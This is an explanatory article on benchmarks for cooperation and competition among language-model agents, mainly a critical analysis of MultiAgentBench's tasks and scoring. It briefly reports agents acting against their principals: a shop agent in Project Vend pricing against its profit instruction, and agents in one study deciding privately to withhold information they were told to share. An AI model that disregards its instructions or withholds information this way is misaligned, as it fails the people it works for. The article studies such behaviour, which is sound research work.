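# Benchmarks for cooperation and competition among language-model agents

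## What it means to test agents for cooperation and competition

A language-model agent is a language model that works toward an assigned goal in steps, using tools and exchanging messages. The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a web search or a message to another agent, and feeds the results back in. Developers now often run several agents on one task, for instance to write a program together or to haggle on behalf of two people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. Multi-agent benchmarks place two or more agents in each task and score how well they work together, how well they compete, or both.

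*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), the main example in what follows, covers both cooperation and competition, with tasks that range from joint research proposals to bargaining. It reports one score for the result of a task and another for the agents' communication and planning.

Such scores need careful reading because different causes can produce the same result. Suppose a buyer agent may spend up to $100 on a used bicycle, and the seller's agent has orders to accept nothing below $60. After a few messages they settle at $95, which is a bad price for the buyer because the seller would have accepted much less. The buyer agent may have been generous or poor at bargaining, or its prompt (the written instructions it starts from) may have told it to close the deal quickly.

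### From a run to a score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines three useful terms. A trial is one attempt at a task, and testers run several because a model's output varies between attempts. The transcript is the full record of a trial, and the outcome is the state of affairs at its end. It matters which of these two a tester grades, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

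The harness is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, turn order and stopping rules. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. Suppose the harness ends the bicycle negotiation after five messages from each side. A buyer agent that accepts $95 in its fifth message at least gets the bicycle, but with twenty messages the same model might have paid $75. In practice, the differences can be large. When *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved existing benchmarks to one common harness, Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.7 points lower on MultiAgentBench's bargaining tasks than in the original set-up.

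Some results can be scored without judgement, such as a price or whether a program passes its tests. For work that is harder to check, such as a research proposal, testers often use a model judge, which is a language model that grades a transcript or product against a rubric. The rubric consists of written criteria and a point scale. For example, it might give a proposal five points if the plan is new and feasible, and one point if it only restates known work.

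Model judges can grade open-ended answers, but their grades vary between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them frequently against human experts. *UniClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of real-world agent tasks, had three experts grade the same 50 runs as its automatic judge. The judge agreed with the experts' majority on pass or fail in 92.0% of cases. Its completion scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' scores, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the human ones. A judge may therefore be fairly reliable on whether a task was done but much less reliable on how well it was done. Scoring the quality of negotiation or teamwork depends on this second, harder kind of judgement.

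### Shared goals, opposed goals and mixed motives

What counts as doing well depends on how the agents' payoffs relate to one another. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, sort situations by how far the parties' interests coincide:

- A shared goal: two agents repair a database, and each receives 10 points if it works again and 0 if it does not.
- Opposed goals: two agents play Go, and the winner receives 1 point while the loser receives −1.
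- Mixed motives: footballers on one team each receive 10 points for a win and 2 points for every goal they score themselves.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the football example without the numbers. The bonus gives a striker a reason to shoot when a pass would serve the team better, whereas without it every player would be content with whatever role wins the match. Mixed-motive settings also include social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting even though all would do better if all cooperated.

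Pure opposition is rarer than the fame of chess and Go suggests. Dafoe and colleagues consider the simplest games, in which two players have two moves each. If these games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 of them, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure opposition even rarer, because two of the players can usually gain by siding against the third.

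Mixed motives also come in degrees. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write an agent's payoff as

payoff = α × (own gain) + (1 − α) × (shared gain), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0 only the group's result counts for the agent, and at α = 1 only its own.

Bargaining is a mixed-motive setting. In the bicycle trade, neither side gains anything without a deal. At $80 the buyer pays $20 less than its limit and the seller receives $20 more than its minimum, so both prefer the deal to walking away. (Economists call the two limits reservation prices, and the $40 between them the surplus.) But raising the price from $80 to $95 moves $15 from the buyer to the seller. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless classify bargaining under conflicting goals, next to Werewolf, a party game in which one team deceives the other. That label fits the haggling over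 price but leaves out the common interest in reaching a deal. The omission matters for scoring because a buyer that treated the trade as a pure contest might turn down $85 and walk away, giving up a $15 gain and costing the seller $25.

### Group success, ability and inclination

A score can describe the group's result, what an agent can do, or what it tends to do. In the example, selling the bicycle for $95 is a complete success when judged by the group's result, because the pair captured the whole $40 between them, as they would have at $65.

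*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This suggests testing the buyer agent by telling it to pay as little as possible, running the trade many times, and checking whether the price is regularly well below $80. One $95 deal under vague instructions is weak evidence about whether the agent can negotiate a low price.

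Inclination is what an agent tends to do when it could do otherwise. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. Researchers also use the term propensity, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define as a systematic tendency in a model's behaviour. They note that in the usual models of test performance, more ability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. They therefore multiply two S-shaped curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, so that success is most likely between the two limits. Willingness to concede plausibly follows this pattern, since a buyer agent that concedes too little loses the bicycle and one that concedes too much pays $95.

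Cooperativeness and competitiveness are separate traits. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperativeness as a tendency to prefer joint outcomes and competitiveness as a tendency to prefer relative advantage. An agent can be high on both, as in team games, or low on both, so a low cooperation score is not evidence that an agent is competitive.

In these terms, a buyer agent's generosity is an inclination, incompetence is a lack of ability, and obedience means that its behaviour mostly reflects its prompt. The formula from Hao and colleagues gives generosity one exact meaning. With α = 0 and the $40 total as the shared gain, the buyer agent has no reason to prefer $65 to $95. Rewriting the prompt helps separate these explanations. If the agent pays $65 when told to minimise the price, it already had the ability, and the earlier $95 came from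 its instructions or from a habit that instructions can override. If it still pays $95, poor bargaining becomes the likelier explanation, though a strong enough tendency to please would produce the same result.

A real case was similarly ambiguous, but with the agent as seller rather than buyer. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent built on Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The losses alone do not show whether the agent lacked the ability to make a profit or the inclination. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes from its prompt, which told it to generate profits, so it was not following that instruction when it set those prices. Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report attributed the failure to ability, saying that the agent "made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully". The technology news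 site The Decoder cited both inclination and ability, concluding that agents without strict guidelines often act too friendly and lack business acumen.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) had ten copies of one model play 20 rounds of an information-sharing game. Each agent needed information held by others to complete its tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all were instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple script that always asked, always answered and always submitted finished work completed 204 tasks on average, which the researchers used as the ceiling. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, a shortfall pointed to agents failing to share. When it answered all the requests, a shortfall pointed to agents failing to ask or to submit work properly.

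| Model | Agents do everything | System makes requests; agents share | System shares; agents ask and submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, two 2025 models, did badly as groups for opposite reasons. The o3 agents could ask and submit almost perfectly but shared too little. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared readily but did the rest of the work poorly. Someone who saw only the group results would have judged both teams weak and might have tried the same remedy on each.

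It is less certain how far the sharing column measures willingness to share. Yadav and colleagues write that agents "choose not to (or fail to)" send information. When o3-mini agents made their own requests, truthful replies amounted to 94.6% of requests, but when the system requested every missing piece, the group reached only 17.2% of the ceiling. Difficulty handling so many messages could explain part of that drop. But a small payment for each truthful reply improved the results of models that had shared little, which suggests that they could have shared before. The agents' private reasoning also contained explicit decisions to withhold information, although the researchers concede that such text may rationalise a choice rather than determine it.

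### Why a test of one agent is not enough

Testing each agent alone, for example with questions about negotiation tactics or half of a joint coding job, does not avoid these complications, because in any game one agent's result depends on the choices of the others. Suppose a buyer agent immediately accepts a price of $95. It has bargained well if the seller's agent would have walked away rather than take less, since $95 was then the best price available. The same acceptance is a blunder if the seller was ready to drop to $60.

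The problem is worst when motives are mixed. In a two-player game with completely opposed interests, a player can look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the opponent does. The buyer agent, however, can only guarantee that it avoids a loss, by never paying more than $100. Any gain depends on the seller. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents in mixed-motive settings, is based on the same observation that each agent's best policy depends on its partners' policies.

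In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, run in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of the company's employees, with an agent on each side of every trade. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that people whose agents ran on the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got better financial results than those whose agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and that many did not notice the difference. A price in such a market reflects the gap in skill between the two agents as well as the skill of either one.

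Agents that share a goal still depend on their partners. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, traces failures to agents that leave out key information, break promises, or misjudge what their partner is doing. A solo coding test cannot expose the last two faults, because an agent working alone has no partner to make promises to or misjudge.

The choice of partners is therefore part of the test. Yadav and colleagues filled each group with copies of a single model, so o3's 16.9% is its score among copies of itself. A lone o3 agent among nine agents that share freely might do much better. A scripted partner that behaves the same way in every trial makes models easier to compare, but the score then measures how well an agent deals with that script, and the agent can do well by exploiting habits that no other partner has.

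## How MultiAgentBench is built

MultiAgentBench runs its tasks on a harness called MARBLE (Multi-agent Coordination Backbone with LLM Engine), which controls who an agent's partners are, which messages it receives and how long it can work. Zhu and colleagues built six kinds of task on this harness. A model can lose points because of a rule in the harness as well as through poor teamwork.

### One run through MARBLE

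In one of the database tasks, an online shop's database has become slow and five agents have to find the cause. The harness first runs ordinary queries on a PostgreSQL database, then queries that cause one of five faults. For example, it may insert far too much data at once, or add needless indexes (lookup tables that speed up searches but slow down changes to the data).

The run starts from a configuration that contains the task, the data, a profile of each agent and the relations between agents. MARBLE turns the relations into an agent graph, a set of triples such as (agent 1, collaborates, agent 2). Other relations include "supervises" and "negotiates". Two agents can exchange messages only if a triple connects them. If all five database agents are connected to one another, ten pairs can exchange messages. Without the link between agents 1 and 2, agent 1 can pass a clue to agent 2 only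 through one of the other three.

MARBLE separates planners, which divide up the work, from actors, which carry it out. In the database tasks, a planner gives each of the five agents one possible fault to investigate. The agent responsible for locks might look at `pg_locks`, a built-in list of the locks that different processes hold on the data. Its prompt tells it which lists to look at, but it has to write the query and interpret the result itself. The agents also have to compare findings, because the symptoms overlap. The harness sends its faulty queries from 100 threads at once, so processes may wait for each other's locks even when the real fault is something else, and an agent that had seen only the locks could easily blame them.

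Agents act through tool calls, in which the model names a function from a fixed list and supplies the details it needs. Zhu and colleagues describe the cycle of action and result with two formulas, which in words are:

action = π(earlier actions, shared memory, own memory)

next observation = Env(action)

Here π stands for the agent's way of choosing an action, and Env for the environment, such as the shop's database or a game world. The list of functions depends on the task. Bargaining agents have six, including functions for making an offer and for walking away. Agents in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, have eleven, including functions for placing a block and for handing one to a teammate.

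A model that struggles to produce valid calls will do badly however well it works with others. In Minecraft, MARBLE could execute fewer than half of the calls from Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 80% for the other two Llama models and almost 100% for the two GPT models. Zhu and colleagues give this as the main reason Llama-3.1-70B built almost nothing.

After each action, MARBLE saves the result in memory. A shared memory holds common knowledge and joint decisions, while each agent's own memory holds its experiences and observations. An agent's own memory has a short-term and a long-term part. The short-term part drops its oldest entries first, and the long-term part had no size limit in the experiments. Since a long history may not fit into a prompt, MARBLE searches the stored text and adds the passages that seem relevant. This makes failures harder to interpret, because when an agent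 ignores a teammate's discovery, the model may have overlooked it or the search may have left it out of the prompt.

The cycle repeats until the agents finish or reach the iteration limit. MARBLE then passes the run's records to an evaluator for scoring. The limit was 5 iterations for research tasks and 20 for Minecraft, although the Minecraft appendix also describes stopping each case after the tenth turn. This discrepancy could affect the results. When Zhu and colleagues tried six limits on ten Minecraft tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the task score rose between 1 and 7 iterations, dropped sharply at 10 and recovered at 20. They suggest that long interactions may produce conflicting instructions, but with only ten tasks the drop could also be chance.

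### Communication structures and planning methods

MARBLE supports four communication structures, which differ in who plans and who talks to whom:

- Star: one central planner assigns tasks to all the actors and collects their reports.
- Tree: a top-level planner delegates to lower-level planners, which in turn direct the actors.
- Chain: the actors stand in a line, and each passes its decision to the next.
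- Graph (also "graph-mesh"): the actors form a network, talk to each other directly and plan at the same time.

The name "graph" is slightly confusing because the agent graph records the permitted links under every structure, including a star or a chain.

In the shop example, a star would have all five agents report to the planner, which could weigh the evidence about locks against the evidence about indexes. In a chain, the first agent would pass on its decision before hearing from anyone else, so a mistaken diagnosis could mislead the other four. Chains make more sense when each step depends on the previous one, as when programmers must choose a data format before writing the code that uses it.

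Zhu and colleagues also define four planning methods for the central planner:

- Plain prompt ("vanilla"): the planner receives a direct instruction to write a plan, without worked examples.
- Chain of thought: the planner reasons step by step, using the task, the agents' profiles and past performance, and summaries of earlier subtasks.
- Group discussion: several agents contribute ideas and point out constraints before the plan is final.
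- Cognitive self-evolving planning: the planner writes down what it expects each task to achieve, compares this with what happened, and uses the lessons in the next round of planning.

The last method resembles Reflexion, an earlier technique in which an agent writes comments on its failures and reads them before trying again. For example, if the planner predicts that the agent investigating indexes will have an answer after one round, but that agent returns only an error message, the planner stores the mismatch in memory and might then assign a second agent to help.

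MultiAgentBench compared planning methods using the star structure but ran its main comparison of models using the graph structure, so a model's main scores are poor evidence of how it would perform as a team's sole planner. The two structures are not fully distinct, however, because the database agents form a graph but still receive their assignments from a planner.

### The six scenarios

Four of the scenarios give all agents a shared goal. Werewolf sets two teams against each other, and bargaining has mixed motives.

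| Scenario | Goal structure | Agents per case | Source of the cases | What sets the task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Shared | Unspecified; modelled on the authors of a paper | 100 AI papers from the ResearchTown project | Model judge |
| Minecraft | Shared | Unspecified | 100 target structures from the VillagerAgent project | Rule |
| Database | Shared | 5 | 10 simulated databases with 5 possible faults | Rule |
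| Coding | Shared | Unspecified | New tasks that a Llama model based on SRDD, a set of software tasks | Rule in the main text, 5-point ratings in the appendix |
| Werewolf | Opposed teams | Unspecified; 9 in a sample game | 100 saved games between GPT-4o agents | Rule |
| Bargaining | Mixed motives | 4 (2 buyers, 2 sellers) | 100 products from an Amazon dataset | Model judge |

It is unclear how the coding tasks are scored. Zhu and colleagues list coding among the tasks with rule-based scores, such as accuracy, but their appendix describes a 5-point scale that covers how well the code follows instructions, whether it runs, and whether it is consistent and of good quality. A program can check whether the code runs, but the bonus points for "innovative" code depend on judgement. The coding score is therefore not an objective test result like the share of correctly placed blocks in Minecraft.

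There is a similar problem with the number of database cases. The main text gives 100 cases for each shared-goal scenario, but the appendix gives 50 for the database, which matches ten databases with five faults each. If each case were run once and marked right or wrong, Llama-3.3-70B's score of 28.5% would require 14.25 correct answers out of 50, or 28.5 out of 100. The score must therefore involve some averaging, perhaps over repeated runs.

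The profiles also shape what the agents do. In the research tasks, each agent receives a description of a real author's interests, based on their publications, and all the agents are linked as collaborators. In bargaining, the profile includes personality traits, such as how trusting the agent is, and a negotiating style drawn at random from aggressive, cooperative and neutral. GPT models then wrote a detailed strategy to suit each profile. A buyer's generous offer may therefore come from its profile rather than from the model. The profiles belong to a fixed dataset, so they need not favour one model over another, but they make it harder to tell what any model would do without them.

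In Werewolf, agents send every message to the environment instead of using the usual system of writing directly to each other. The environment passes messages on when the rules of the game allow. The tested model plays only the villagers, and GPT-4o always plays the werewolves, so each model faces the same opponent.

Language models thus take part in almost every stage of the benchmark. They wrote many of the cases, act as the agents, rate communication and planning, and track milestones, the intermediate goals used for a separate measure, the milestone KPI. For bargaining, a model judge also applies a rubric to the negotiation. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well an agent's style suits the other models involved.

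### Models and settings

Zhu and colleagues tested five models. Three were open models from Meta (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters), and two were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini). They chose models that support function calling because MARBLE requires it.

The main experiment used these settings:

- The communication structure was a graph.
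- The temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words, was 0.7.
- Each action could be at most 1,024 tokens long. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, and 1,024 of them make up roughly 750 English words.
- Communication could last for at most five iterations.

The last two limits may suit some tasks better than others. An offer in a negotiation needs only a line or two, but an agent that tries to write a whole program in one action could run out of space.

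All five models date from 2024 or earlier and, as of October 2026, are well behind the leading models. The results therefore do not show how well current agents cooperate or compete, or whether the same models would still score highest. The results are still useful for studying the benchmark itself, for instance to see whether a high coordination score goes with a high task score.

### The preprint and the conference version

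Zhu and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in March 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The abstract on the paper's page in the association's online archive omits two claims that appear in both the preprint and the abstract of the conference paper. One is that GPT-4o-mini had the highest average task score, and the other is that the graph structure performed best in the research scenario.

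The omission does not reflect a change in the data. All 60 scores in the main results table of Zhu and colleagues' conference paper match the preprint's, as do the detailed Werewolf results. GPT-4o-mini still has the highest simple average across the six tasks, at 52.7, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B at 48.0.

That lead depends on Minecraft, however, where GPT-4o-mini scored 33.60 and Llama-3.1-70B, which made many unusable tool calls, scored 0.21. Without Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B averages slightly higher, at 57.6 to 56.6. The highest average is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini is the best at teamwork. The average also combines scores that measure very different things, such as correct block placement and a judge's opinion of a research idea.

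The online abstract still states that cognitive planning improves milestone achievement by 3%, but the paper's chart of planning methods shows a lower milestone KPI with cognitive planning (49.87) than with a plain prompt (52.37). The task score is exactly 3 points higher with cognitive planning (76.67 against 73.67). The 3% in the abstract may therefore be the gain in task score, mislabeled as milestone achievement, unless it comes from a different comparison.

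The conference version also adds three tables that report a larger check of the coordination ratings against human judgement, using 360 samples. Two more new tables count what Zhu and colleagues call emergent behaviours, which the preprint had illustrated mainly with individual cases. A language model read the transcripts and looked for three patterns: agents choosing what to reveal and when, players becoming divided by trust or suspicion, and agents changing tactics to suit their role.

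| Pattern | Werewolf (500 sessions) | Bargaining (1,000 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective sharing of information | 493 | 892 |
| Divisions over trust | 498 | 5 |
| Changes of tactics to suit a role | 290 | 881 |

The contrast in the second row is probably largely due to the tasks. Werewolf players must work out whom to trust, whereas buyers and sellers know which side everyone is on. Calling selective sharing "emergent" also overstates it, because a Werewolf player with a secret role has to decide what to reveal in any normal game. Nearly every Werewolf session contained the first two patterns, so their presence hardly distinguishes the models. Changes of tactics varied more, from 38 of 100 sessions with Llama-3.1-8B to 89 with Llama-3.3-70B, but the count does not measure whether the changes helped.

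## Scoring shared work: milestones, research proposals and rule-based tasks

In the four scenarios with a shared goal, MultiAgentBench's task score rates what the team produced: a research proposal, a program, a block structure or a diagnosis. The milestone KPI covers the steps along the way. Zhu and colleagues report these task scores:

| Model | Research | Coding | Minecraft | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
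| GPT-4o-mini | 84.13 | 65.10 | 33.60 | 45.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.87 | 59.90 | 6.12 | 34.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.80 | 62.10 | 0.21 | 53.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.00 | 56.60 | 9.15 | 28.50 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.20 | 55.50 | 5.05 | 45.00 |

All four columns have a maximum of 100, but they measure different things. A research or coding score is an average rating out of 5 multiplied by 20, so 80 means an average of 4. A Minecraft score is the percentage of blocks the agents placed correctly, and a database score is the percentage of correct diagnoses.

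### The research task

Each of the 100 research cases starts from a published AI paper in the ResearchTown dataset. Zhu and colleagues chose 33 easy, 34 medium and 33 hard ones. The agents take on the profiles of the paper's authors and receive its introduction, along with an instruction to develop a new research idea. They can use seven functions to find papers, look up a researcher's publications and co-authors, and read web pages.

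The team's proposal has to answer five questions:

1. What is the problem?
2. Why is it interesting and important?
3. Why is it hard?
4. Why hasn't it been solved before?
5. What are the key components of the approach and results?

In one sample proposal, the agents suggest training a model to recognise new kinds of malware in network traffic from a few labelled examples. They name two public datasets, choose two measures of success and list better detection among the expected outcomes. The task ends before anyone trains the model or runs the test, so the "results" in the fifth answer are predictions.

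A model judge then rates the proposal from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria:

- Innovation: whether the idea is new and advances the field.
- Safety: whether it raises ethical, legal or safety concerns.
- Feasibility: whether it is practical with current resources and technology.

The judge's prompt requires strict scoring, with a 1 on all three criteria if the judge cannot piece together a coherent set of five answers. The task score is probably the plain average of the three ratings, in which case a team that produces nothing usable still scores 20.

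### What the proposal ratings can distinguish

The five models' research scores run from 70.20 to 84.13, which corresponds to average ratings of 3.5 to 4.2. GPT-3.5-turbo is clearly behind, but the three Llama models are within 0.05 of a rating point of each other. Llama-3.1-8B scores slightly higher than two models with almost nine times as many parameters. It may be as good as they are at writing proposals, or the ratings may be too coarse to show the difference. Zhu and colleagues take GPT-4o-mini's lead as a sign that the underlying model's abilities are decisive, but the near tie between the Llama models fits that conclusion poorly.

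Averaging three criteria also hides what kind of proposal a team wrote. Ratings of 4 for innovation, 5 for safety and 3 for feasibility give a score of 80, but so do ratings of 2, 5 and 5, which would suit a harmless idea that is easy to carry out because others have already done most of it. The safety rating probably raises most scores without distinguishing between the models, since a judge would find little unsafe in a typical proposal about image recognition or data compression.

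The prompt may also have steered the judge towards a score of 80. Its formatting example has ratings of 4, 5 and 3, and three of the five models scored between 80.00 and 80.87. That could be a coincidence, but Zhu and colleagues could have checked by changing the numbers in the example and rating the same proposals again.

Innovation is especially hard to rate under these conditions. In the sample task that Zhu and colleagues print, the "introduction" given to the agents already describes the original paper's method and its successful results, so a team could propose a small variation on finished work. The judge would have to compare the proposal with the introduction to detect this, and would have to rely on its recall of the literature to detect copying from any other paper.

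The judge may not receive the whole proposal. According to the documentation of MASEval, a separate evaluation toolkit with its own version of the benchmark, MARBLE cuts each agent's result to 1,000 characters and has a language model summarise what is left. The sample malware proposal has more than 2,000 characters. If one agent submitted all of it, the cut would fall in the third answer, and the judge would not receive the method. Results from other agents might supply some of the missing content. MASEval's developers also warn that they have not yet validated their version against the original.

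Expert ratings of the same proposals would help settle these doubts. Zhu and colleagues compared model ratings with human ones for communication and planning, but not for research ideas.

These doubts also apply to other experiments that used the research tasks. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that the tree structure had the lowest task score and used many tokens, and that group discussion was the worst of the four planning methods. Small differences in task score mean little unless they persist when the judge rates the same proposals several times.

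### Milestones and credit

The milestone KPI is meant to show which agents contributed, because a proposal's rating does not show whether five agents worked on it or one did everything. After each iteration, a language model reads a summary of the work, decides whether the team has reached a milestone, and lists the agents that contributed. In the research tasks, a team reaches a milestone by writing a meaningful set of five answers or by significantly improving an earlier set.

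Each agent's own KPI is the share of milestones to which it contributed, and the team's KPI is the average over all agents:

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

Here n_j is the number of milestones credited to agent j, N is the number of agents, and M is the number of milestones.

Suppose a team of five agents has four milestones, and the agents receive 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 credits. That makes 8 credits out of a possible 5 × 4 = 20, so the KPI is 0.40.

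It would be natural to read 0.40 as "the team completed 40% of the work", but that is wrong. The team may have reached all four milestones with two contributors each. It may also have missed one milestone and had two or three contributors to each of the others, which can produce exactly the same credits. The KPI combines two quantities:

KPI = share of milestones reached × share of the team credited per reached milestone

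In the first case this is 1 × 2/5, and in the second it is 3/4 × 8/15. Both equal 0.40.

The second factor lowers the scores of teams that divide their labour. If five specialists each complete one of five milestones alone, their KPI is 5/25 = 0.20, even though they have finished the job without duplicating work. A team in which one agent completes all five milestones and the other four do nothing also gets 0.20. To reach 1.00, every agent would have to contribute to every milestone, which would waste effort in many projects.

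It is also unclear what M is in the research tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe two methods for setting milestones. In the first, GPT-4 drafts a list before the run and experts review it. The second detects milestones during the run, and the research prompt is part of this method. If M counts only the milestones that the model detected, a team that wrote one draft and stopped could score as high as a team that improved its draft four times. If M is fixed at one per iteration, a team that writes an excellent draft immediately is at a disadvantage because it has little left to improve.

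### Why the KPI falls as teams grow

The research prompt contains one more restriction. When several agents contributed to a milestone, the model is to list only the "top 2 to 3 core contributors". Each milestone can therefore bring at most three credits, and M milestones at most 3M. For a team of three or more agents, this puts a ceiling on the KPI:

KPI ≤ 3M / (N × M) = 3/N

This ceiling is a deduction from Zhu and colleagues' prompt and formula, and they do not mention it. It applies only if the model follows the prompt, and it may not hold in other scenarios, whose milestone prompts they do not print.

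| Agents | Highest KPI with three credits per milestone | Highest KPI with two credits per milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

(With one agent there can be only one credit per milestone.)

The ceiling matters for an experiment on team size. Zhu and colleagues selected 20 papers with at least seven main authors each and gave the research task to teams of 1, 3, 5 and 7 agents. The KPI fell as the teams grew. The researchers describe this as an expected trade-off between the complexity of working together and performance.

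But the KPI would probably have fallen even if the larger teams had worked just as well. The formula divides a limited number of credits among the agents, so the ceiling drops from 1.00 with three agents to 0.43 with seven. The ceiling is 1.00 for both one and three agents, but the KPI would still drop between those sizes whenever the model named only two of the three agents.

The experiment's other results also show little sign of a decline. The average task score rose gradually with the number of agents. The coordination score rose sharply between one agent and three, partly because a lone agent has no one to message and a run without messages gets 0 for communication.

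Larger teams may still have had real difficulties. If the KPI fell more steeply than 3/N, the formula alone would not explain the drop. Multiplying each KPI by the number of agents would test this, because the result is the average number of credits per milestone. For instance, KPIs of 0.48 with five agents and 0.34 with seven would both mean about 2.4 credits per milestone, so there would be no decline.

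Team size also affects how to interpret the KPIs from the comparison of planning methods, where cognitive planning scored 49.87 on a 100-point scale. That score is half of the maximum for three agents but 83% of the maximum for five. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many agents they used in those runs.

### Minecraft: counting correct blocks

The Minecraft score needs no judge. For each structure, the harness compares what the agents built with a blueprint:

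hit rate = matching blocks / blocks in the blueprint × 100%

A block matches only if its type, location and orientation are all correct, so the score is objective but gives no credit for near misses. A team that builds an otherwise perfect ten-block tower one space too far east scores 0, the same as a team that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues simplified the rest of the task. They gave the agents the position and orientation of every block, put all the materials in a container nearby, kept the agents from wandering far from the site, and removed creatures that might have interrupted the work. The agents do not have to design anything or search for materials, so they mainly have to follow the instructions accurately and share out the blocks. Even so, the best model, GPT-4o-mini, placed only about a third of the blocks correctly. All five models did worse on structures with more blocks.

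Llama-3.1-70B's score of 0.21 amounts to about one correct block in 480. MARBLE could execute fewer than half of this model's tool calls. Failed calls compound because an agent scores only after it has fetched a block, walked to the site and placed the block. If placing a block takes four calls, each succeeds or fails independently, and the agent does not retry, then an agent with 80% valid calls places the block 41% of the time. With 50% valid calls, it does so only 6% of the time.

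Making executable calls was not enough for success, however. Almost all of GPT-3.5-turbo's calls were executable, yet it scored 5.05, less than the two Llama models, which had about 80% executable calls. Its agents presumably made many calls that worked but placed the wrong block, put it in the wrong position or did nothing useful. The share of executable calls helps explain one extreme result but does not predict how the other models rank.

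The hit rate also does not show whether teamwork helped. That would require comparing the team with a single agent placing blocks for the same amount of time, but Zhu and colleagues varied the number of agents only in the research tasks.

### Database diagnosis: a 40% score by guessing

Each database case has one of five possible causes. The agents may name two, and their diagnosis counts as correct if either is right.

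Allowing two answers is reasonable because the faults overlap, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that more than one answer can be defensible. For example, to create the fault "fetching too much data", the harness must first insert a large amount of data, which is itself one of the five possible faults. A one-answer rule would penalise a team for identifying a fault that was really present.

But allowing two answers out of five also makes it easy to be right by luck. If all five faults are equally common, a team that always names the same two, without looking at the database, is correct in 40% of cases. The models scored between 28.5% and 53%. Llama-3.1-8B (34%) and Llama-3.3-70B (28.5%) would have done better with this strategy. The best score, 53% for Llama-3.1-70B, is equivalent to knowing the answer in about 22% of cases and guessing in the rest.

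Even that modest success may be luck. If there were 50 cases, as the appendix indicates, and each ran once, random guessing would score between about 26% and 54% in 19 out of 20 attempts, and all five models fall within that range. Averaging over repeated runs would narrow the range and make the highest and lowest scores harder to attribute to chance.

A score well below 40% could mean that the agents were misled by a conspicuous symptom, such as the locks that appear under several faults, or that they failed to return two usable answers. A table of the faults each team named would show which had happened.

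### Coding: a rubric with two stages

Coding agents have complementary roles, such as debugging or writing test cases, and can use functions to draft, run, review and revise code. Zhu and colleagues built the tasks around four patterns of collaboration, including handing work from one specialist to another and writing tests alongside the program.

Scoring has two stages and a maximum of 5 points. A program first earns points for following the instructions, running without errors, and being consistent, well documented and efficient. Only programs with at least 3 points enter the bonus stage, where they can earn more for flawless execution, innovative solutions and exemplary coding practice.

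This rubric requires a judge, although the main text calls the coding score rule-based. MASEval, which is meant to match MARBLE's methods, also describes the task-specific scores as model-based, but gives only research and bargaining as examples.

The distinction matters because the five models' average ratings lie between 2.8 and 3.3, near the threshold for the bonus stage. At that threshold, a slightly more generous judge adds a fraction of a point and also makes the program eligible for the bonus. An average of 3 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that every program was just acceptable, or that half were excellent and half nearly worthless. Reporting the share of programs that run and the share of hidden tests they pass would remove much of this uncertainty, but Zhu and colleagues report neither.

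### AgentWorld: progress over many rounds

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, gives partial credit differently. It places teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game and gives them 100 tasks written by people. The time limit ranges from 25 to 55 rounds, and each agent takes one action per round. The agents have different skills, possessions and starting points, and can learn about each other's situation only by sending messages.

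In the first task, for example, a team of three has to make a magic staff, which takes five sticks and a bead. The lumberjack can cut logs, the woodworker can turn one log into four sticks, and the wizard has the bead. One log is not enough, so the woodworker has to tell the lumberjack this or receive a second log without asking. At the end, a short program checks whether any agent is holding a staff.

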